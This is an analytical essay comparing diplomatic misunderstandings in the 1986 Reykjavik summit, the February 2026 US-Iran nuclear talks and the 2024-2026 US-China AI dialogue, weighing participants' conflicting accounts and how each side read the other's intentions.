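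Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share missile defence seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so giving away its most advanced weapons technology would be "a second American Revolution". He added that he did not think the president knew what the project contained. Gorbachev mainly doubted that Reagan could deliver. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share, and Savranskaya and Blanton think the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have fought the idea fiercely. The generals would have had a reasonable argument, because a rival who knows how a defence works is better able to defeat it.

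A president who wanted superiority could also have promised to share missile defence, so Reagan needed to add a commitment that such a president would have been unwilling to make. Selling the Soviet Union the milk factories would have been weak evidence of his intentions. A promise not to deploy a defence until the Soviet Union had its own or agreed to the deployment would have been much stronger, because a government seeking an advantage would have lost it by waiting, whereas Reagan would have lost little if he only wanted insurance in a disarmed world.

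Gorbachev's text came close to asking for this, since it left the period after ten years to negotiation. Reagan's final text gave either side the right to deploy missile defences on its own and did not mention sharing. But during the last session he repeated orally that the Soviet Union could have the results of the research, according to FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993).

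### Understood but not believed

By the second day, the leaders understood each other's positions well. Reagan had accurately summarised the Soviet fear that the United States might strike first and use its defences to stop the retaliation. He replied that both sides would have eliminated their ballistic missiles before anyone deployed a defence. Gorbachev knew about Reagan's pledge to the American public and had designed his proposal to let Reagan keep it. He said he was hearing Reagan's argument about gas masks and maniacs for probably the tenth time and that it still did not convince him.

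Gorbachev and Reagan disagreed about the motives behind their positions. Gorbachev suspected that the United States would use the years of disarmament to prepare a weapon that would give it superiority. Reagan denied this but, according to the State Department's notes of the third session, admitted that his denial would do no good because Gorbachev had only his word for it. He then said that only the Americans had evidence to justify mistrust, and cited Marx, Lenin and the missiles in Cuba. Gorbachev replied by asking about Reagan's speech calling for a crusade against socialism.

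Some of this distrust had a factual basis. Reagan repeatedly complained that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government conceded in 1989 that it did. Gorbachev also had reason for distrust, because the US government had changed its interpretation of the treaty in 1985.

Reagan was almost certainly wrong to suspect that Gorbachev did not want an agreement. At the end of the Soviet record, Reagan tells him, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." The American notetaker left this out and had the leaders exchanging regards to Nancy Reagan. In private instructions the week before, Gorbachev had pushed for an agreement harder than some of his colleagues liked, and had warned only that the meeting might fail. On the flight home he told his aides that he was more optimistic than before and that Reagan had not been completely free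 to decide. Two days later he described Reagan to the Politburo, where he had to seem tough, as a class enemy with "a caveman outlook".

### What the defence was worth

Both leaders probably overrated the technology. Reagan said that the United States would need less than ten years to develop it, but in 1996 the country still had no weapons in space that could destroy a missile. Soviet experts had long been sceptical. In 1967 the Soviet government cancelled a project for a national missile defence after a scientific committee decided that it could not work. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev's scientists had told him that SDI probably would not work, and that if it did, the Soviet Union could cheaply defeat it with decoys and extra warheads.

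Gorbachev partly accepted this advice. He told Reagan that SDI was of no military concern and that the Soviet response would be different and cheaper. After the summit, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, he called the main danger political, because SDI would create suspicion. Yet in the last session he said that a defence in space would let the United States destroy the Soviet Union's offensive potential. He may have been exaggerating in one of these statements, but they can also be reconciled. The Soviet Union could overwhelm a defence with extra warheads only if it still had them, and the agreement under discussion would have taken them away. A defence that stops 100 warheads would stop 1% of an attack with 10,000 but half of an attack with 200. The scientists' reassurance was therefore weakest for the years after the cuts, when Gorbachev would have been relying on it.

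Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish strategic weapons. But their refusals show that Reagan preferred no agreement to one that confined SDI to laboratories, and that Gorbachev preferred no agreement to one that allowed it in space. Given those preferences, no deal was acceptable to both leaders that Sunday, and clearer explanations would not have changed that.

Each leader's ranking of the outcomes depended on what he believed about missile defence. If Reagan had known that SDI would have nothing ready by 1996, he could have accepted the restriction and lost only some political support. Gorbachev could have allowed the tests if he had been equally sure. This is the strongest argument that the summit missed an opportunity, but it depends more on an error about the technology than on any failure to communicate. It also requires both men to have been more confident about future research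 than anyone could have justified in 1986.

An agreement might not have survived in Washington anyway. Reagan's follow-up directive of November 3 omitted what he had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then warned that giving up ballistic missiles alone would require much more spending on conventional forces. In December Gorbachev told colleagues that his own generals were "hissing among themselves" about disarmament.

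### Medium-range missiles on their own

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted that the agreement on medium-range missiles was part of the package, so it lapsed when the talks failed. On February 28, 1987, he offered to negotiate on these missiles separately, without conditions on SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the 100 warheads that each side would have kept under the Reykjavik terms. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* partly credits Nitze's skill inside the bureaucracy, along with both leaders' ambitions.

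The treaty shows that the package had been a bargaining position, at least for these missiles. By February Gorbachev preferred a separate agreement to none. He may have preferred it in October too, but held back in the hope of winning limits on SDI. Or he may have changed his mind after Washington retreated from what Reagan had said in Iceland. Before the summit he had told his aides to remember the task of getting the American Pershing II missiles out of Europe, calling them "a gun pressed to our temple", but after it his insistence on the package was keeping them there.

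Gorbachev's objection to SDI was not necessarily a bluff. Soviet medium-range missiles could not reach the United States, so giving them up did not make an American missile defence more effective. Until 1989, he continued to link cuts in strategic missiles, which could reach the United States, to limits on defences. The START treaty of 1991 reduced strategic missiles without any new limits on defences, which Cameron regards as a victory for the American idea of stability.

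## The United States–Iran nuclear talks of February 2026

In February 2026 American and Iranian envoys met three times, with Oman as mediator, to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme. After the third meeting, Oman's foreign minister said a deal was within reach. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, less than 48 hours after that meeting. The evidence on these talks is mostly what participants told reporters, whereas historians of Reykjavik can compare both governments' notes. Participants often spoke anonymously and after the attack, when they had reason to justify or condemn the war.

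### Enrichment and the Tehran reactor

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need less than 5 per cent, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes before 20 per cent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all seven, it has to remove 965 other atoms to reach 20 per cent, but only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

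The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level with no legitimate civilian purpose in its programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks*. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had 441 kilograms of this material. A bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so the stockpile held enough uranium-235 for nearly twelve bombs, or somewhat fewer after losses. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, so nobody outside the country could check what had happened to the stockpile.

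The Tehran Research Reactor makes medical isotopes. The United States supplied it in the 1960s, and Argentina later converted it from weapons-grade fuel to fuel enriched to 20 per cent. It uses five to seven kilograms of this fuel a year. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had 45.5 kilograms in fuel assemblies, enough for seven or eight years. This fuel contained less than half the uranium-235 in one bomb. To enrich it further, Iran would first have had to turn the solid fuel back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the plant for doing so.

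### Three meetings in three weeks

In April 2025 Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer serving as Trump's envoy, suggested that the United States could accept Iran enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, then backed away from the idea. The 2025 talks collapsed in June, when Israel attacked Iran days before Witkoff was due to meet the Iranians in Oman.

On February 6, 2026, Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, met the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Muscat. The Omanis carried messages between the delegations, although American officials later recalled exchanges that must have been face to face. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, attended in dress uniform while an aircraft carrier was stationed off Iran. According to the American account, Araghchi asked whether this was a threat, and Witkoff joked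 that Cooper "just happened to be in the neighborhood".

The second round was in Geneva on February 17. Afterwards an unnamed American official said Iran would return with detailed proposals in two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Iran Hail Progress in Nuclear Talks After Trump Threats* (2026). Two days later Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal. The delegations met in Geneva again on February 26, and Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, announced "significant progress" and technical talks in Vienna the following week. On February 27 Trump said he was "not happy" with the negotiations, and that afternoon he authorised the attack.

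### What the participants reported

| | Omani mediator | American officials | Iranian ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third round | Substantial progress; broad terms possible "tomorrow" | A dead end | Serious discussion, with disagreements left |
| The 60 per cent uranium | Iran would dilute it to the natural level | Iran had to hand it over | Iran offered to dilute it but not to send it abroad |
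| Future enrichment | Less important if Iran kept no stockpile | Iran wanted to enrich up to 20 per cent | Iran had a right to enrich |
| Missiles | A matter for talks between Iran and its neighbours | Iran never arranged those talks | Not part of the nuclear talks |

Albusaidi spoke on the record in CBS News' *Full Transcript* the day before the attack. The American version comes largely from two anonymous officials in The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026). These officials seem to have been the negotiators, so their briefing doesn't independently confirm what Witkoff said on television.

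Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was the best-placed outsider and took part in the third round. He said in March that there had been "no agreement" on many issues but that "maybe" a deal was possible. The *Guardian* reported that Britain's national security adviser, Jonathan Powell, had also attended and thought Iran's offer good enough to prevent a rush to war. A spokesperson for the prime minister denied that Powell had been in the talks, according to Reuters (2026).

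Accounts of the American position on enrichment also conflict. On February 20 Araghchi said that Washington "has not asked for zero enrichment" and that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment (Heavey, 2026, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*). Trump had publicly demanded a complete halt. According to FDD's *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026), a briefing from a Washington institute that opposed any Iranian enrichment, American negotiators reportedly made the same demand in Geneva on February 26, with no expiry date.

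Araghchi may have been right about February 17 if the Americans made the demand only at the later meeting. He may also have been distinguishing a permanent ban on enrichment from a ten-year halt. Witkoff later said that he had discussed ten years without enrichment, with the United States paying for the fuel, and that Iran "flatly rejected" it, according to Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on 'inalienable right'*. Araghchi may instead have misrepresented the American position to make a compromise look closer. That position was unsettled. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) cited American officials who said that Washington might let Iran enrich a little for the Tehran reactor. Araghchi's statement was soon out of date, because the plan Iran brought to Geneva on February 26 included a pause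 of several years.

### What Witkoff made of the reactor

*U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the Americans misunderstood Iran. Davenport, the Arms Control Association's director for nonproliferation policy, obtained recordings and transcripts of the briefings that Witkoff and others gave on February 28 and March 3.

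Witkoff told reporters that Iran was using the Tehran reactor as a pretext to stockpile uranium for weapons, citing the seven or eight years' supply of fuel Iran held for it. As Davenport points out, the IAEA had described this fuel in public reports, and Iran had reason to keep a reserve because it had struggled to buy fuel in the past. Witkoff also wrongly said that Iran was enriching uranium at the reactor and that the IAEA had been unable to inspect anything in Iran since June 2025, although inspectors had visited the reactor that December.

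These errors mattered because Iran had based its proposal on the needs of research reactors. Officials described the proposal to Davenport, who had not seen it. Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years (five, according to an unnamed source in *Was diplomacy with Iran really doomed to fail?*). It would then enrich to at most 20 per cent, using up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges, to fuel the Tehran reactor and others it planned to build over ten years. It would accumulate no enriched gas and would accept broad inspection. Witkoff thought Iran was lying about the reactor, so he believed the whole plan was deceptive.

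He also objected that 20 per cent was more than five times the limit in the 2015 deal. It was, but the time Iran would need to make bomb material also depends on how many centrifuges it has and how much enriched gas it has stored. One bomb requires at least 112 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium. If Iran had kept its promise not to accumulate any, it would have had to produce that much first, with inspectors watching.

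Davenport thinks the proposal as it stood was too permissive to be an effective barrier to a bomb, and the two sides had not discussed verification in detail. Thirty cascades could have made up for a missing stockpile fairly quickly, so Witkoff may have been right to worry even though he misunderstood the reactor. Davenport criticizes him for treating an opening offer as proof of bad faith when he could have bargained over its size.

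At the same meeting, Witkoff tested Iran's intentions by offering it free reactor fuel for life. He reasoned that Iran would accept if it only wanted isotopes. The Iranians called the offer an assault on their dignity, and he concluded that they wanted enrichment for another purpose. But Iran would probably have refused even if its aims were peaceful. Its negotiators had long said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to enrich, and they had little reason to rely on American fuel after Trump had abandoned one agreement and bombed Iran during talks on another. Congress could also have blocked the supply.

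Suppose Witkoff initially thought Iran was equally likely to want enrichment for reactors or for weapons. Suppose also that Iran was certain to refuse the fuel if it wanted weapons, and 90 per cent likely to refuse it if it wanted reactors. The refusal should then have raised his estimate of the chance that Iran wanted weapons only from 50 to 53 per cent.

Witkoff made these statements after the attack, while defending it, so they are imperfect evidence of what he understood in Geneva. However, the anonymous officials also said that the section on the reactor had alarmed the negotiators when they read it.

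### The 460 kilograms

Two days into the war, Witkoff told Fox News that at the first meeting the Iranians had said "directly, with no shame" that they had 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. He said they knew it could make eleven bombs and were proud of having evaded oversight. He took this as the start of their negotiating position.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, gave a different version in Raw Story's *Iranian minister says Trump official lied about how war began*. He said the Iranians had passed on an estimate by European experts that the material could yield about 10.2 bombs, but had not said they would enrich it further. An unnamed Gulf diplomat told the broadcaster MS NOW that Araghchi had been explaining that the material could "all go away" in exchange for sanctions relief. Latin Times reported that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the diplomat's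 claim.

Witkoff and Takht-Ravanchi agree that the Iranians mentioned the size of their enriched uranium stockpile and how many bombs it could make, but they disagree about why. Anyone could work out both figures from IAEA reports. Somebody offering to give up a dangerous stockpile would naturally begin by describing the danger, and Witkoff could have heard that as a threat.

Other evidence suggests that Iran made an offer. Albusaidi said on February 27, before the argument about the remark began, that Iran had agreed to dilute the material. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, by Goldston, quotes Araghchi as saying in March that he had offered to do so. But only the unnamed diplomat connects the offer with the remark of February 6. Araghchi could have been both boasting and bargaining. Notes made at the time would be better evidence than anyone's later memory, as with the unofficial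 American remarks about test-ban inspections in 1962.

The phrase "give up" was also ambiguous. Albusaidi said that Iran would give up the uranium, then explained that this meant diluting it and turning it into fuel. The Americans wanted it out of the country. An American official said that Iran's written proposal described handing material to the United States, but Faucon and colleagues reported that Iran had refused to send any abroad. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), Davenport's analysis for the Arms Control Association, did not mention dilution until she updated it after Araghchi's interview, so the offer may have been oral.

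### The case that Iran was stalling

American officials did not think they had misunderstood anything. In their account, they asked Iran on February 17 for a full written proposal before the next meeting but did not receive one. On February 26 the Iranian delegation presented one page saying that Iran did not want a nuclear weapon. When Witkoff and Kushner asked for the detailed proposal, the Iranians handed over about six pages but would not let them take the document to Washington.

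Araghchi's public statements support part of this. He said on February 20 that he expected to give the Americans a draft in two or three days. If the officials are right, he was late and brought it only when he came to Geneva. But the unnamed American official's promise of a proposal "in two weeks" implied a date of about March 3, and by that timetable Iran was early. A stalling government might refuse to let the Americans keep a copy, but so might one that feared a leak to its opponents at home.

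The officials mainly argued that Iran had offered political victories and some concessions while keeping the "building blocks" of a bomb. They also recalled that Araghchi had said on February 17 that Iran would never let the Americans achieve by diplomacy what they had failed to achieve by force, and had then tried to take it back. Andrea Stricker, an analyst at FDD, said Iran could easily import isotopes and that enriching to 20 per cent took 90 per cent of the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium. If she is right, the medical argument for enrichment was weak even though the reactor was genuine.

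It is less clear what Iran would have gained from delay. One of the officials said Iran was moving more nuclear facilities underground, and satellite photographs showed activity at two bombed sites. But the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified on March 18 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. Iran might simply have hoped to wait until the American fleet left.

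The officials' complaint about missiles is the least convincing. They had agreed to leave the subject to Iran and its neighbours, and then treated Iran's failure to hold a regional conference within three weeks as a "tell". Albusaidi described only a general agreement to start a dialogue. Meanwhile, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was saying publicly that Iran's refusal to discuss missiles with the United States was a big problem, so Iran was hearing two American positions.

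### A deadline in March

On February 19, Trump set a deadline of 10 to 15 days, which would have expired between March 1 and March 6. The attack came on the ninth day. Technical talks were to begin in Vienna on March 2, and Albusaidi had expected the negotiators themselves to meet again within a week.

Davenport suggests that Iran misread how long it had, or that Witkoff never made the timetable clear. If Iran was relying on Trump's own words, it understood them correctly, but they were false. Aaron David Miller, a former State Department diplomat, told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) that Trump must have known there would be no further round. Davenport thinks Trump had probably decided on war by the end of the third round, and she cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributed its timing to a chance to kill Iran's leaders. In that case, the planned meetings may have helped mislead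 Iran, whether or not anyone arranged them for that purpose.

Iran had some warning, because the June 2025 attack had also come days before a scheduled meeting. On February 26, Edmund Fitton-Brown of FDD wrote that he could hardly imagine any outcome except a sudden American strike while talks were officially continuing. The same day, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group took the Americans' willingness to continue as a sign of common ground, according to WYSU's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026).

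The uncertainty also affected how each side interpreted the Iranian proposal. A government that expects several more meetings has good reason to ask for 30 cascades and settle for fewer, but negotiators who think they are at the last meeting see the same request as a final answer.

### The mediator, the missing experts and the public

Albusaidi openly wanted more time for the talks. A mediator who wants more time will report progress in almost any circumstances, so Trump could learn little from his optimism. Albusaidi also described several points as agreed ("I think we have agreement on that, in my view") without distinguishing what Iran had offered from what the Americans had accepted. The American officials said that he and the Iranians had wanted them to sound positive in public after the third round, but that they had not felt able to do so.

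According to *Was diplomacy with Iran really doomed to fail?*, Witkoff and Kushner apparently brought no American nuclear or Iran specialists, and were negotiating over Ukraine at nearly the same time. Grossi was there to answer technical questions, not to advise Washington on what to trade. An American specialist could have explained the fuel reserve in a few minutes and suggested a smaller programme to propose in return. Without one, the envoys were poorly equipped to judge the terms, so they seem to have judged Iran's sincerity from its reactions to free fuel and regional talks.

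Witkoff's public claims had the same weakness. A week before the war, he said Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. PolitiFact noted that American officials had made similar estimates in 2022 and May 2025, but both came before the bombing. Rubio said on February 25 that Iran was not enriching uranium.

Both sides also made statements to audiences at home that the other side could hear. Witkoff said on television that Trump was curious why Iran had not "capitulated", and Araghchi replied, "Because we are Iranian", according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. Just before the last meeting ended, Iranian state television reported that Iran was determined to continue enriching uranium, although its delegation had proposed pausing enrichment.

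### Was there a deal to be had?

The United States wanted Iran to surrender its enriched uranium, dismantle its three main nuclear sites and stop enriching, and Trump wanted this done quickly. Iran wanted to avoid a war, escape sanctions and keep some enrichment. American intelligence agencies had not found that Iran had decided to build a bomb, though they thought it had put itself in a better position to do so. Witkoff came to believe that Iran wanted enrichment only for weapons. Araghchi appears to have believed that Trump might accept limited enrichment and that there was time to negotiate it.

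The American officials said that Kushner told Trump after the third round that the United States could probably get "an Obama-plus deal", stronger than the 2015 deal, but that it would take months. The officials are anonymous, but their account is more credible because they had an interest in saying that no deal was possible. The account suggests that the envoys had a reasonable idea of what Iran would accept, despite their mistakes about the reactor. Trump chose to attack, so he apparently preferred war to that deal. If so, there was no zone of agreement on February 27 unless Iran was willing to concede much more.

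Better advice could have changed this by altering how much Trump valued such a deal. Davenport believes that the envoys' reports made him more impatient, though she doubts that anything short of Iranian capitulation would have averted the attack. Iran might also have offered more if it had known the real date. But it had refused to give up enrichment even after the bombing of June 2025, so a complete reversal in February 2026 seems unlikely.

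A ceasefire began in April. In June the two governments agreed to a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The United States was therefore willing to accept, at least as a first step, something close to what Araghchi says he offered in February. He says fighting resumed 15 days after the memorandum.

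By November the two governments were exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to an unnamed source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi said on the record that he would negotiate over the 60 per cent uranium but not send it abroad. He also asked what use an agreement was if the other side broke it two months later.

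Neither government could still have misunderstood the other's main demands, yet they disagreed on the same two points as in February. This suggests a real conflict of interest, although a war had by then given Iran more reason to want a deterrent and to distrust American promises. Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters on December 1 that the United States no longer needed an agreement.

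## The United States and China on artificial intelligence, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2024. By the end of 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not said publicly what would count as one, and they used different names for the technology. Their internal records are closed, so the evidence is mostly official statements and press reports.

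### From Geneva to Washington

The first meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American delegation, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. They discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which limited what it could buy.

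In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The promise was easy to make because neither government had announced a plan to automate that decision. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was falling behind.

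The United States and China discussed AI again in 2026, this time through officials who negotiate tariffs instead of the diplomats and security advisers who had handled the subject in Geneva. On September 21 China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic consultations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two teams.

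Later that week President Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

| | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

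The American entries come from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese entries follow Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the dialogue should discuss next. The American and Chinese versions differ little except in the name.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin still expected it that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of one by early December. They may have held it quietly or postponed it.

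### What the words cover

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but this is not a promise to adopt it. When Bessent used the term in a speech in November, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) put the Chinese translation in quotation marks. If Xi agreed to the term, Chinese officials have not used it in public.

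The American term is confusing in English too. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any person. Rendall and colleagues suggest such a machine might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. A Chinese official preparing for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might reasonably expect to discuss how people could lose control of a superintelligent machine, then find that the Americans wanted to discuss cyberattacks by existing models.

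Chinese creates a different difficulty because one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm by accident, and "security" to mean that outsiders cannot steal it or break into it. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should guard against risks from AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translated these as "safety risks", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) called them "security risks". Xi presumably said *anquan*, and a translator would have had to guess whether he meant safety, security, or both.

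The difference could matter for the incident channel. Suppose Norland and Estmark promise to report serious *anquan* incidents, and Norland's translators write "safety incidents". Thieves copy a powerful model from a Norland laboratory. Norland doesn't report the theft, because no system has malfunctioned. Estmark learns of it from its spies and concludes that Norland broke its first promise. General Short misread "hostile action" in 1941 for a similar reason, since he and Washington had different dangers in mind.

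Negotiators could prevent this by listing the events that require a warning, without having to agree on a term for them. But a government may prefer a vague promise, since reporting a theft would reveal how badly it protects its laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

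### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described at least two different commitments. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later spoke only of launching major operations.

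The first version would require someone's approval before a ship's defences could shoot down an incoming missile. The last would let an officer approve a campaign and leave the individual attacks to machines. In the Chinese account, Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but the published summary does not connect this with the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

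Bessent may have accurately described something Xi said in private, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific promise, as Soviet officials may have done with Wiesner's remarks about inspections in 1962. Only notes of the meeting could show which happened. The 2024 statement covered far less, but each government could read what the other had published.

Both armed forces also have a reason to interpret the understanding narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its opponents. Human approval takes time, and a commander who suspects that the other side has stopped waiting for it will be tempted to do the same. Liao thinks commanders under pressure could, without clear limits, rely on AI recommendations even if a person formally approves each one.

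### Is China racing?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both as signs that many Americans think a race has begun. They conclude, however, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

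If they are right, this could become a perceptual dilemma. But China's apparent restraint may instead reflect a shortage of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and the latest rules have slowed some Chinese models, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A government that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much like one that did not want to race. If a shortage is the reason, China's restraint could end once it has enough chips.

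China's effort to make chips is equally hard to interpret. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Companies would need a supply that Washington could not cut off whether they hoped to overtake American laboratories or only wanted to stay in business.

Each government may also read too much state intent into what the other country's companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power after its program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human. They had some reason to, because the American armed forces buy from private companies, and the Pentagon has since given AI contracts to Google and three other developers. But a company may be pursuing AGI for profit or scientific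 prestige while its government has no settled plan for using it. Americans could likewise attribute too much of DeepSeek's work to the Chinese state.

Estimates of who is ahead also leave room for disagreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Both could be true, but the first figure suggests a close race and the second an easy American lead. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current tests of its abilities as imprecise and often wrong. Each government could therefore believe it was winning, like the two parties in Fearon's example who were both sure of victory.

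### What the export controls are for

Washington justifies its chip controls as a matter of national security, while Beijing presents them as an attempt to hold China back. Bessent's explanation includes both ideas. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Because this argument makes safety depend on American dominance, a Chinese official could understand it perfectly and still object.

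On November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rules followed allegations that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China through a data-centre operator in Singapore, so American officials may have been closing a gap in the old controls rather than pursuing a new aim. Even so, the timing might have looked like deliberate pressure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blamed the new rules on divisions inside the administration. Bessent played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If the newspaper is right, Chinese officials avoided the common mistake of seeing another government as more united than it is, and concluded that Trump was worth cultivating.

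On December 1 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Three days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused countries that abuse export controls of building a "technological iron curtain". Chinese leaders may privately believe Colby despite what their spokesman said. But Colby could have given the same assurance whatever the United States intended, and he also said Washington insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, which may be what worries Beijing.

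Anews reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are capable of hacking and trained on sensitive data, so it does not reject such controls in principle. Both governments therefore seem to accept that some AI is too dangerous to sell freely. They disagree about whether the American rules are limited to such AI.

### Talk of slowing down

American calls to slow AI development come from people who do not speak for the president. After the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump had told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business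 Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A Chinese analyst would be mistaken to read Ansari's statement as a shift in American policy.

The talks Bessent described in November would cover warnings, methods of testing models before release, and human judgement. He did not mention limiting how fast either side develops AI. Officials have so far said little about a slowdown, so there are few statements whose sincerity anyone could test.

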